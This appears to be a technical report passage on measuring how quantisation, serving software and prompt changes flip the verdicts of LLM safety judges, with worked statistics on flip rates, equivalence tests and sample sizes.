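Among the general models, Hu found that Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest weighted error in most conditions and OLMo had the lowest when at most 5% of the content was harmful. At exactly 5%, the formula gives OLMo a lower weighted error than Qwen2.5-32B only if a miss has less than about 3.7 times the weight of a false alarm. Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B at 16 bits on three benchmarks and quantised on the other four, so the averages for Qwen2.5-32B mix two builds. Hu left it out of the main ranking because of this and because it had only one run.

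The formula also shows when the old build in the earlier example is better than the new one, which has a false-alarm rate 1 percentage point lower but a miss rate 2 points higher. If half the items are unsafe, the old build is better whenever a miss is more than half as bad as a false alarm. If 5% are unsafe, a miss must be more than 9.5 times as bad for the old build to be better, and if 0.5% are unsafe, more than 99.5 times as bad.

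### When scores shift but their order doesn't

Quantisation can change verdicts without making a judge worse at telling safe items from unsafe ones. In the earlier reward-model example, lowering two scores by the same amount pushed one below a fixed threshold but left their order unchanged. AUROC depends only on the order of scores, so such a shift would not change it.

Abbas and colleagues found shifts of this kind in small chat models that answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 1B's share of "yes" answers fell from 48% to 38%, although the correct answer was "yes" for 62% of the questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose by 0.037. Adding one constant to every "yes" logit removed all of that increase when the constant was learned from half of the questions and applied to the other half. SmolLM2-135M's share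 of "yes" answers fell further, from 58% to 19%, but that model was barely better than chance even at 16 bits.

A similar shift in a safety judge would look like a loss of sensitivity or a rise in false alarms, depending on its direction. An operator could often reverse it by using labelled items to choose a new threshold, unless the service returns only a label.

Changing the spread of the scores can also change verdicts if the threshold isn't 0.5. Hu divided each general model's margins by a constant to make its probabilities match its accuracy. This changed no verdicts at 0.5, because it kept the sign of each margin. But the constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and dividing a margin by 6 lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.68, so an operator who kept a threshold of 0.90 would stop flagging that item. For the same reason, the proportional shrinkage of margins that Wu and colleagues propose could change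 verdicts at a strict threshold without changing any at 0.5.

### Do conclusions about quantised models depend on the judge?

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tests whether a quantised chat model that still writes well also stays safe. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of these combinations, text quality fell little or not at all, but the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by at least 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 68 points, for Llama 3.2 1B quantised with GPTQ.

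Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the items that Gemma 3 12B, the main judge, had labelled. The 89.9% agreement mentioned earlier is an average. They agreed on 98.0% of questions about bias but only 73.8% of those about truthfulness. Claude was stricter than Gemma about harmful answers that came with a disclaimer. Kadadekar reports that all ten cases remained in the same category after the relabelling.

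The largest losses are very unlikely to depend on which judge labelled the replies. The judges disagreed on 8.9% of items when labelling refusals. If they disagreed that often for both the original and the quantised model, and every disagreement pushed the change in the same direction, switching judges would move the measured change by 17.8 percentage points. Five of the ten losses are larger than this.

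The smaller losses are less certain. In the 3-bit format Q3_K_S, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell 13.6 points by phrase matching, but the largest change the judge recorded for any model in that format was 8.2 points, which would miss the 10-point cut-off. The two methods differed by as much as 65 points on one model's refusal rate. Models that lost more refusals also began their refusals in more varied ways, so phrase matching may have misclassified some of them, as it did in Kadadekar's batching study.

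The main judge was probably quantised too. Kadadekar ran it on a laptop GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory, and its 12 billion weights would need 24 gigabytes at 16 bits. This matters little for comparisons between models if the same build judged all of them. The paper has no human labels to check the verdicts against, so both judges could share the same errors.

Abbas and colleagues collected human labels. They compared eight chat models, each with fewer than 2 billion weights, at 16-bit and 4-bit precision on 520 harmful requests. The table shows the average change from 16-bit to 4-bit precision, in percentage points.

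| Method | Change in refusals | Change in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | −4.7 | not measured |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | not measured | +3.5 |
| WildGuard | −4.2 | +3.9 |
| Estimate based on human labels | −3.6 | +2.6 |

All four methods indicate that the 4-bit models were less safe, but WildGuard's estimate of the increase in harmful replies is 1.5 times the human-based one. Even the human-based estimate is uncertain, because two people labelled only 100 replies and the calculation assumes that people would label similar replies the same way at both precisions. If the rate of harmful replies within groups of similar replies differed by 2.6 points between precisions, the increase would disappear, and the sample is far too small to rule that out.

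### Are flips negligible beside other errors?

One view is that the effects of numerical precision are too small to worry about because judges make so many other errors. Red Hat AI's 4-bit version of Llama Guard 4 had average recall 0.8 points lower than the 16-bit original, which itself missed 43% of harmful items. The choice of judge can also matter far more than its numerical precision. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that labelled the same 1,000 items, 83 of which were real safety violations, and one flagged 196 while the other flagged 116.

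Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on a set of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

A judge can also be very consistent but wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general language models as judges of answer quality and correctness, not safety. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but on one benchmark it matched the human preference only 81% of the time, even with ties excluded. It also had the strongest bias towards answers in a particular position. Most of such a judge's errors would remain even if its verdicts never changed between two builds.

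This view is largely right for a claim about one model's true rate of unsafe replies. It is less convincing for comparisons between models, where errors largely cancel only if they stay the same. A judge that misses 40% of unsafe replies from both models will still usually rank them correctly, but a 1-point change in specificity reversed the ranking in the earlier example. The differences researchers look for can be just as small. Abbas and colleagues' main effect was 2.6 points, and *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes only slight moves towards compliance in two quantised Qwen models on one refusal benchmark.

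Averages can also hide verdict changes that go mostly in one direction on particular kinds of content. For example, the 4-bit Llama Guard 4 lost far more recall on a test of stereotypes than on average, so an evaluation consisting mostly of such items would overstate the judged models' safety by more than the average loss suggests.

Many flips fall on borderline items, where the correct verdict may be unclear even to people. In Abbas and colleagues' study, the two annotators' agreement on which replies were refusals scored only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the sample deliberately included difficult replies. A flip on such an item isn't necessarily an error, but flips can still bias a comparison if one model produces more borderline replies than another, for example by adding disclaimers to harmful instructions. Most of the flips would then affect that model's score,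 so an evaluator should count flips separately for each judged model.

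## How can a judge swap be set up so that only one thing changes?

An operator can find out how precision affects a judge by changing the serving software and the number format in separate steps and keeping everything else the same. If both change at once, comparing the old and new builds shows how many verdicts changed, but not whether the software or the number format caused the changes.

### Why a direct comparison can mislead

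Suppose an operator wants to replace a guard model running in BF16 on vLLM with a cheaper 4-bit copy on Ollama. Both builds label the same 1,000 stored replies, and 60 verdicts differ. The 4-bit weights are an obvious possible cause, but any of several other differences could also have caused some of the flips. The two backends may use different chat templates, Ollama may add a start token and a repetition penalty, the default temperatures and length limits differ, and the kernels add numbers in a different order.

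Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) has a similar problem. A software project published it on its own website, apparently without peer review. The tests used three small chat models rather than judges, and software scored the replies mostly by looking for set phrases. The table shows the average safety score of Llama 3.2 1B on 468 prompts that test refusals, bias and truthfulness. TGI is a serving program from Hugging Face.

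| Precision | Ollama | vLLM | TGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 85.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 87.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 16-bit (FP16) | not tested | 62.8% | 62.5% |

Banterhearts attributes the 24.8-point drop from 8-bit Ollama to 16-bit vLLM to the backend. But that step also changes the precision, the weight file and the prompt template. Precision is an unlikely cause, since going from 4 to 8 bits on Ollama changed the score by only 1.8 points. The results can't show whether the template, the tokeniser or the arithmetic is responsible. Banterhearts favours the template but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational.

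Adding an FP16 build on Ollama would have separated the effect of precision from the other differences. Comparing the formatted prompts would have tested the template explanation directly. The averages also mask opposite effects. Llama 3.2 3B refused more jailbreak attempts on Ollama than on vLLM, but fewer direct harmful requests (49% on 8-bit Ollama versus 69% on vLLM).

### A path or a grid

The simplest remedy is to make the swap in steps, changing one thing at a time. In the guard example, the operator would first move the BF16 judge from vLLM to Ollama, then replace the BF16 file on Ollama with the 4-bit one. Verdicts that flip in the first step do so because of the software, and those that flip in the second do so because of the precision.

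A grid tests every precision on every backend. This takes more work, but it shows whether the effect of precision depends on the backend. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many replies out of 1,000 each build labels unsafe.

| | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 64 | 66 |
| 4-bit | 58 | 52 |

The total change from BF16 on vLLM to 4-bit on Ollama is −12. If the backend is changed first, the backend accounts for +2 and precision for −14. If precision is changed first, each accounts for −6. Both breakdowns are correct, but only the full grid shows that quantising this judge has a larger effect on Ollama (−14) than on vLLM (−6). That could happen if one backend's 4-bit kernel also rounds the activations.

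If a backend can't run a particular 4-bit format, the operator can load a copy of the 4-bit weights expanded to 16 bits. A judge released in 4 bits is easier to move between backends. For example, vLLM and Ollama both run gpt-oss in MXFP4, so an operator should be able to change the backend of gpt-oss-safeguard without converting its weights to another precision.

The flips from separate steps don't necessarily add up to the number of flips between the first and last builds, because a two-label verdict that flips in both steps returns to its original value. If each of two steps flips 10 verdicts, the first and last builds could differ on any even number of verdicts from 0 to 20.

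### An example with separate steps

*Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) tested such a path on decision models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. Each model reads a text, a question and a list of lettered options, and the software calculates a probability for each option from the logits of the letters. An operator can read a guard model's verdict from the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" in the same way. However, the decision models answer general, medical, legal and financial questions in Chinese, and none of the tests measured their accuracy as safety judges.

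The table shows the results for the largest model on 1,200 decisions. Q8_0 is an 8-bit format for GGUF files, which llama.cpp runs.

| Step | What changes | Same top option | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 in Transformers to BF16 GGUF | backend | 99.17% | 10 |
| BF16 GGUF to Q8_0 GGUF | precision | 99.17% | 10 |

Changing the software altered as many decisions as halving the number of bits. With only 10 changes, the true rate for each step could be between about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the exact match is partly luck. The quantisation was also mild, and 4-bit weights would probably change more decisions.

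For the model with 2 billion weights, switching the precision alone changed 11 decisions, and switching both the backend and the precision changed 15. The backend switch must therefore have changed at least 4 by itself.

Yan and Guo also ran a much larger test, with 307,900 decisions for each model.

| Model | Same top option | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
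| 0.8 billion weights | 98.92% | 1,185 | 1,240 | +0.018 points |
| 2 billion weights | 99.00% | 1,105 | 1,101 | −0.001 points |
| 4 billion weights | 99.19% | 948 | 1,002 | +0.018 points |

Accuracy barely moved because the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. The paper attributes these changes to quantisation, but the test compared Q8_0 in llama.cpp with BF16 in Transformers, so the backend changed too. Judging by the smaller test, precision may account for only about half of the changed decisions.

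On questions that asked for a rating, the two builds agreed on the most likely level 96.6–97.1% of the time. Changes were roughly three times as common on these questions as across all questions. Neighbouring levels often had similar probabilities.

Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and then merging it into the main weights. Merging can also change the model's decisions, even before quantisation. It changed 0.45–0.68% of decisions although both versions ran in Transformers, because the merged weights had to be rounded to BF16. An operator who tests a guard with a separate adapter but deploys a merged file should treat merging as its own step.

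### Freeze the replies and the files

The first step in a judge swap is to store the judged model's replies once and give every build exactly the same text. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this to compare older and newer versions of general language models as judges of research proposals. They changed the weights rather than the precision, but the design works for either. They stored 348 proposals, identified each model by the hash of its exact revision, and fixed the prompts and analysis scripts before they generated any scores. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do.

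One newer judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals in the main test. Rewording the prompt restored some variation but did not change version 3.1's scores. The failure therefore depended on the combination of weights and prompt. A safety judge build could likewise work well with one policy and badly with another, so operators should test each policy they plan to use.

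The operator should record hashes for the weight file, the tokeniser and the chat template, as well as the versions of the backend and its libraries. Banterhearts used software packages labelled "latest" and warns that both this label and Ollama's model names can later refer to different files, so recording names alone is not enough. It is also safest to make the quantised file directly from the reference file, as Yan and Guo did, because a downloaded conversion may have been made from a different source file.

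### Compare the tokens

The next check is whether both builds receive the same token IDs, the integers that represent the prompt. It should cover the full prompt, including the template, the policy, the conversation and the markers just before the verdict.

A backend may add a start token to a finished prompt, as Ollama did in the tests by Pape and colleagues, so it is best to compare token IDs where they enter the model. If a backend doesn't expose them, its reported prompt token count can still reveal an extra start token or a shortened prompt.

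Yan and Guo use the same program to build prompts for training, testing and serving, and their llama.cpp version checks that the tokens match. If a test prompt is too long, the program stops with an error instead of shortening it.

Rewording a judging prompt can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan gave two general chat models two versions of a judging prompt, and the majority preference changed in 5 of 20 cases.

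### Fix the decoding, limits and parsing

The operator should set every option explicitly, even those whose defaults seem sensible. For most comparisons, this means greedy decoding, a repetition penalty of 1.0, and the same context window and output limit on both backends.

A reasoning judge needs a generous output limit because quantisation can make its reasoning longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of their failures, quantised models found the correct answer, then abandoned it and kept reasoning. The models were not judges, but a limit that is long enough for a BF16 judge could cut off its 4-bit copy.

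Both builds also need the same parser, the code that turns raw output into a verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of general language models debate which of two replies was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict, but their software recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as "A" and replaced unreadable later ones with the previous verdict. Because they had no record of parsing failures and hadn't stored the raw outputs, they couldn't tell how much of the change came from the debate.

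A parser for a safety judge should return "safe", "unsafe" or "unreadable", and the operator should keep the raw text. When comparing judges in pairs, Yang and colleagues used only items on which both verdicts were readable. This keeps parsing failures out of the flip rate, but a live filter must still pass or block an item when the verdict is unreadable. The operator should report these items separately and state whether the filter would pass or block them.

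Replacing a missing verdict with the old one is a poor solution because it counts every failure as agreement. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a content filter stopped a hosted judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 items, and the researchers used the earlier scores instead. Three items make little difference here, but a test set full of harmful replies could trigger such a filter much more often.

### Run the reference build twice

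Before changing anything, the operator should run the reference build twice on the same items to measure how many verdicts change without a swap. If the judge will process requests in batches, the second run should use a different order so that the batches differ. Sending one request at a time or using a deterministic mode should bring the number of changed verdicts close to zero.

Background variation can be as large as the effect under study. Yan and Guo sometimes process several requests together and add padding tokens to make them the same length. In one check, this changed 3, 5 and 7 of 630 decisions (0.5% to 1.1%) for the small, medium and large models. These rates are similar to those for changing the backend or the precision, although near ties were probably more common than usual because the questions had nothing to do with the texts.

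The 1,200-decision test doesn't appear to include a repeat of an unchanged build. Some of the 10 changes in each step could therefore be verdicts that flip between runs even when the build stays the same, especially if the two backends grouped the requests differently.

Zhang and Yang needed a null comparison for another reason. They ran their judges at a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling could change the scores. They scored the proposals a second time to measure that effect.

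### Compare logits before labels

Comparing margins can expose problems from far fewer items than comparing labels. If a swap flips 0.8% of verdicts, a 50-item trial has a 67% chance of showing no flips, but the margin will change at least slightly on nearly every item.

Many backends can return the logarithm of each token's probability. For a guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe", the margin is

m = log p(unsafe) − log p(safe).

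The difference between the two labels' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum. The operator should check that the backend returns log probabilities for both labels, since some backends return them only for the few most likely tokens. They should also check whether the backend calculates them before or after applying the temperature and any penalty.

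The pattern of changes in the margins can suggest a cause. Rounding usually moves margins up on some items and down on others, mostly by small amounts. If nearly all the margins move in the same direction, the template or a penalty is a more likely cause, although quantisation can also have this effect. A few very large changes among long prompts suggest that one backend has shortened those prompts.

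Yan and Guo's larger test gives a rough idea of how much an 8-bit swap normally changes option probabilities. The average change was 0.002. In 95% of decisions, no option moved by more than about 0.02, and each model's largest change was between 0.17 and 0.28. If a judge's probabilities typically moved by 0.1 after a similar swap, the operator should look for a fault before counting flips.

When a hosted judge returns no probabilities, Chen and colleagues ask it for a graded score and apply the same threshold to every judge. This gives the operator control of the threshold, but the verdicts then also depend on the scale. The method also fails if the judge gives nearly everything the same score, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did.

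### Change one factor at a time

Once these checks pass, the operator can change the backend while keeping the weights and precision the same. They should compare the tokens and margins again, count the flips in each direction, and find the cause of any surprising result before changing the precision on the new backend. To measure the separate effects of activation precision, GPU type and batch size, the operator should change each one in its own step.

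The last comparison should be between the reference build and the exact build that the operator will deploy, run with its normal traffic settings. Yan and Guo give similar advice for any application that uses a decision threshold. Changing one thing at a time shows where the flips come from, but users only experience the final build, where small effects can combine.

### Exchanging the reasoning of two builds

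A reasoning judge's verdict can flip because the new build writes a different argument or because it reaches a different label from the same argument. An operator could separate these causes by giving each build the other's written reasoning and asking only for the final label. No published study appears to have tried this proposed check on a safety judge.

Suppose build A labels an item "safe" after its own reasoning, and build B labels it "unsafe" after its own. The table shows how to interpret the exchange.

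| A's label after B's reasoning | B's label after A's reasoning | Cause of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | safe | the different argument |
| safe | unsafe | the different final reading |
| unsafe | unsafe | either difference is enough |
| safe | safe | both differences together |

The operator would save one build's reasoning as token IDs, insert it after the original prompt, and have the other build generate only the label. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the saved reasoning would go in the reasoning channel. As a control, each build should also receive its own saved reasoning. If it doesn't return its original label, the insertion itself has changed the label.

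*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) used a similar control in a study of programming problems. One model wrote answers from another model's full reasoning and from a shortened version of it. Comparing the two sets of answers separated the effect of shortening from the effect of the extra call.

Other studies of reasoning models have used parts of the same method. *RATIO* (2026) gave full-precision and quantised models identical reasoning and compared their next-token probabilities. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* made the same kind of comparison and found some of the largest differences at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a judge might change the direction of its argument.

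Most verdict flips between builds of a reasoning judge probably happen because the builds write different arguments. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question. The average probability of the original answer fell for every model tested, so the answers depended on the written reasoning. But reasoning about the wrong question is a far larger change than quantisation would normally cause, and two builds may argue differently about the same item without changing the label.

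### What to record

Pape and colleagues recommend keeping different records for models that researchers run themselves and models they use through a service. The table adapts their advice to judges and adds the parsing records that Yang and colleagues call for. Results from a hosted judge may apply only to the date of the test, so an operator should repeat important evaluations.

| | Local judge | Hosted judge |
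|---|---|---|
| Model | file hash, source of any conversion, precision of weights and activations | exact model name and any revision or system fingerprint that the service returns |
| Software | backend version, optimisation settings and library versions | provider, API version, and any retries or switches to another provider |
| Conditions | type and number of GPUs, batch size | date and time of each run |
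| Prompt | template and token IDs | full text of every message |
| Output | decoding settings, length limits, parser and rule for missing verdicts | the same, as far as the service allows |
| Results | raw output, verdict and margin for each item, and flips in the null comparison | raw output and verdict or score for each item, and flips between repeated calls |

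## How many items and which statistics show that two judges agree?

It usually takes several hundred to several thousand items to show that two builds of a judge flag the same share of items as unsafe, to within 1 or 2 percentage points. The number needed depends mainly on how often their verdicts differ. The most useful results to report are how many verdicts changed from safe to unsafe, how many changed from unsafe to safe, and an uncertainty interval for the difference in the share flagged as unsafe.

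### Flip rate and shift

The flip rate is the share of individual verdicts that a swap changes, and the shift is the resulting change in the overall rate. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the shift, as they do in accuracy.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model, with a BF16 baseline on 25,282 benchmark questions. They counted a flip when an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

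| What changed | Answers flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.8% | +0.08 points |
| FP8 version of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 points |
| FP8 for attention and its stored results only | 9.0% | −0.79 points |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points |

The two FP8 versions flipped almost the same share of answers, but only one of them lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the direction of the flips is better evidence of damage than their number, partly because even a second run flips some answers. This is sensible for a benchmark score, but for a live filter the flip rate matters too, because each flip changes what happens to somebody's message.

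### Kaya's comparison of 4-bit and 8-bit models

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) uses both measures in a safety test. The study is a good example of how to analyse changed verdicts. Kaya quantised the three chat models being judged, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, but used the same judge throughout, so the study doesn't show how often quantising a judge would change its verdicts.

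Each quantised model received the same prompts as its 16-bit original. In the "forced start" test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued it. In the "free start" test, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. An 8-bit copy served as the null comparison because it predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the original.

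| Judged model | 8-bit, forced start: labels changed | 8-bit, forced start: shift | 4-bit, forced start: labels changed | 4-bit, forced start: shift | 4-bit, free start: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The shifts are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model complied more often. None of the 8-bit shifts in the table was significant, although up to a tenth of the labels changed. At 4 bits, only two shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often after a forced start, and Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with jailbreak prompts. In the forced-start test, 4-bit quantisation changed about 18% of the labels for both models but significantly shifted the compliance rate only for Qwen2.5-3B.

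Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. For each of the two significant shifts, Kaya replaced the real rounding error with six random errors of equal size, and the average shift was close to zero (+0.4 and −1.1 points). Doubling the real error made both shifts larger. Reversing its sign gave estimates in the opposite direction, though neither was significant alone. The direction of a shift therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding error. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B, because two of its six random errors also lowered compliance by 6 to 7 points.

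Results for one 4-bit build may not apply to another. In the same two tests, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels but caused no significant shift. If judges behave the same way, each quantised build of a judge needs its own comparison with the original.

The judge, itself a 4-bit model (Qwen2.5-14B), agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the judged model. All the human labels came from one person, Kaya. The judge marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Using the same judge build for both sides of each comparison prevents a change of judge from causing a shift, but the judge's errors can still affect the shift's size. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 6.2 points with the judge's labels and 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) with the human labels.

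### A worked example

Suppose that an operator runs an old and a new build of a judge on the same 1,000 stored replies and gets these (invented) results:

| | New build: unsafe | New build: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old build: unsafe | 44 | 20 |
| Old build: safe | 8 | 928 |

The flip rate is 28/1,000, or 2.8%. The new build labels 52 replies unsafe instead of 64, so the shift is −1.2 points.

The exact McNemar test uses only the 28 flips. If the swap had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would then be p = 0.036, so the shift is significant at the usual 5% level.

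Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test is somewhat too cautious. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.024 here. Neither version helps much when flips are rare. With five flips, the exact test gives p = 0.06 even if all five go the same way, so it needs at least six flips to reach significance.

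An interval shows how large the shift could be. For n items, the standard error of the shift is approximately

√((flip rate − shift²) / n),

with both rates written as fractions. This gives 0.53 points in the example. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side, from about −2.1 to −0.3 points.

An equivalence test compares this interval with a margin, the largest shift the operator is willing to ignore (not the margin between two logits). The builds are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. In the example, the builds are equivalent within 3 points, but the test doesn't show that they are equivalent within 2. They also differ significantly, which is consistent with equivalence because a shift can be real and still be too small to matter.

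The operator must choose the margin before looking at the results. A sensible margin is well below the smallest difference between models that the evaluation needs to detect.

Operators who only need to know that the new build isn't worse can use a non-inferiority test, which checks one end of the interval and sets no limit on how much better the new build can be. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), which compares LLM judges with human annotators, a judge that was better than the annotators passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time but the equivalence test only 3.0% of the time. Non-inferiority may be enough for a live filter if the operator has human labels to define "worse", but a series of evaluations that must stay comparable needs equivalence.

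### A non-significant difference is not agreement

Small tests often find no significant difference because they have too few flips to detect one. If four of 200 verdicts flip from unsafe to safe and one flips from safe to unsafe, p is 0.38, but the 90% interval for the change in the share of items judged unsafe runs from roughly −3.3 to +0.3 percentage points. The new build could therefore be lowering that share by 3 points.

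This problem is common in published comparisons of compressed language models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reanalysed 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a benchmark. Of the 309 comparisons from a more recent set of vendor releases, 17% showed that the two models were equivalent within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

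Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or the item-by-item results a reader would need to test the claim.

### How many items?

Before running a test, an operator can calculate the smallest shift that it would reliably detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give an upper bound for comparisons between 16-bit and 4-bit models:

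smallest detectable shift ≈ 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of items).

The smallest detectable shift is about 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of items). A true shift of this size has at least an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With a flip rate of 2% and 1,000 items, the smallest detectable shift is 1.25 percentage points. With a flip rate of 5% and 200 items, it is 4.4 points. The second test would produce about ten flips, and at least nine would have to go the same way for a significant result.

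A smaller shift may still turn out significant, but the operator can't count on it. The formula also requires a guess at the flip rate. Zhuang and colleagues suggest writing down the guess in advance and recalculating if the upper confidence limit of the observed rate exceeds it. In the worked example, the observed rate of 2.8% has an upper limit of about 4%. If the operator had guessed 2%, recalculating with that limit would raise the smallest detectable shift from 1.25 to about 1.8 points.

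Showing equivalence needs a different calculation. Singh gives this formula for an 80% chance of success when the true shift is zero:

number of items = (1.645 + 0.84)² × flip rate / margin².

This number is too low. Using 0.84 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but both must pass, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the chance that both pass to 80% and increases the number of items needed by almost 40%. The table uses the corrected formula.

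| Flip rate | Smallest detectable shift with 1,000 items | Items to show equivalence within 2 points | Items to show equivalence within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.25 points | about 430 | about 1,700 |
| 5% | 2.0 points | about 1,070 | about 4,300 |
| 10% | 2.8 points | about 2,140 | about 8,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. If the true shift isn't zero, the number can be much higher. In the worked example, a true shift of −1.2 points would be only 0.8 points inside the 2-point margin, and the operator would need about 2,700 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

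These numbers apply only if both builds judge the same items, because separate samples add noise from differences between the items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that testing both models on the same items reduced the number of items needed to detect a difference by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction should be larger for two builds of one judge if they agree more closely than those models did.

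A test with no flips can also be misleading. If the true flip rate is 1%, the chance that 300 independent items produce no flips is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no flips in 300 items therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the flip rate, or 10,000 changed verdicts per million. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a flip.

### What raw agreement and kappa hide

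Raw agreement is the share of items on which two builds return the same verdict, or one minus the flip rate. It can be high just because unsafe items are rare. If a judge flags 2% of items, a broken copy that never flags anything agrees with it on 98% of items.

Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

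Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often each build uses each label, so the same flips can produce very different kappas. The table uses the 20 and 8 flips from the worked example and varies only how many of the 1,000 items are unsafe.

| Labelled unsafe by old / new build | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 506 / 494 | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| 64 / 52 | 97.2% | 0.74 |
| 24 / 12 | 97.2% | 0.21 |

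The low kappa in the last row is a useful warning, because the new build kept only 4 of the old build's 24 unsafe verdicts. But you can't tell from a single kappa whether it is low because verdicts often flip or because few items are unsafe. In Kaya's study, the judge agreed with the human labels on 90% of Qwen3-4B's replies and 81% of Llama-3.2-3B's, yet kappa was lower for Qwen3-4B (0.52) than for Llama-3.2-3B (0.60).

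More extreme cases occur with other judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) checked whether six general language models gave the same safety verdict on a reply after translation. One judge's verdicts on financial advice and similar topics agreed 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.09. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a judge's kappa with human annotators was slightly below zero for two kinds of violation that coding agents rarely committed.

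*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information. AC1 stays between 0.94 and 0.97 in the three cases above, so it does not reveal that the new build lost most of the unsafe verdicts in the last one. The four counts in the worked example's table are more informative than any of these measures, and a reader can calculate every measure from them.

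Agreement with the old build is different from accuracy. Collot and colleagues make this point about choosing judges, where the aim is to match the truth rather than another source of labels. Changing the build can leave the share of "unsafe" verdicts unchanged and still make a judge miss more unsafe items and flag more safe ones, if ten unsafe items become "safe" and ten safe items become "unsafe".

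People need to label only the flipped items to measure the change in accuracy, because the two builds are either both right or both wrong on all the others. In the worked example, that means 28 replies. If the new build were right on 18 of them and the old build on the other 10, the new build's accuracy would be 0.8 points higher.

### Items that share a source

All the calculations above assume that items are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption, for example by including several rewordings of one request. If the new build misclassifies one version, it will probably misclassify the others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested 3,000 pairs of queries and paraphrased replies, all drawn from 50 original queries.

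If every source contributes k items and r is the correlation between changes of verdict within a source, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent items. With 1,000 items, ten per source and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about 270.

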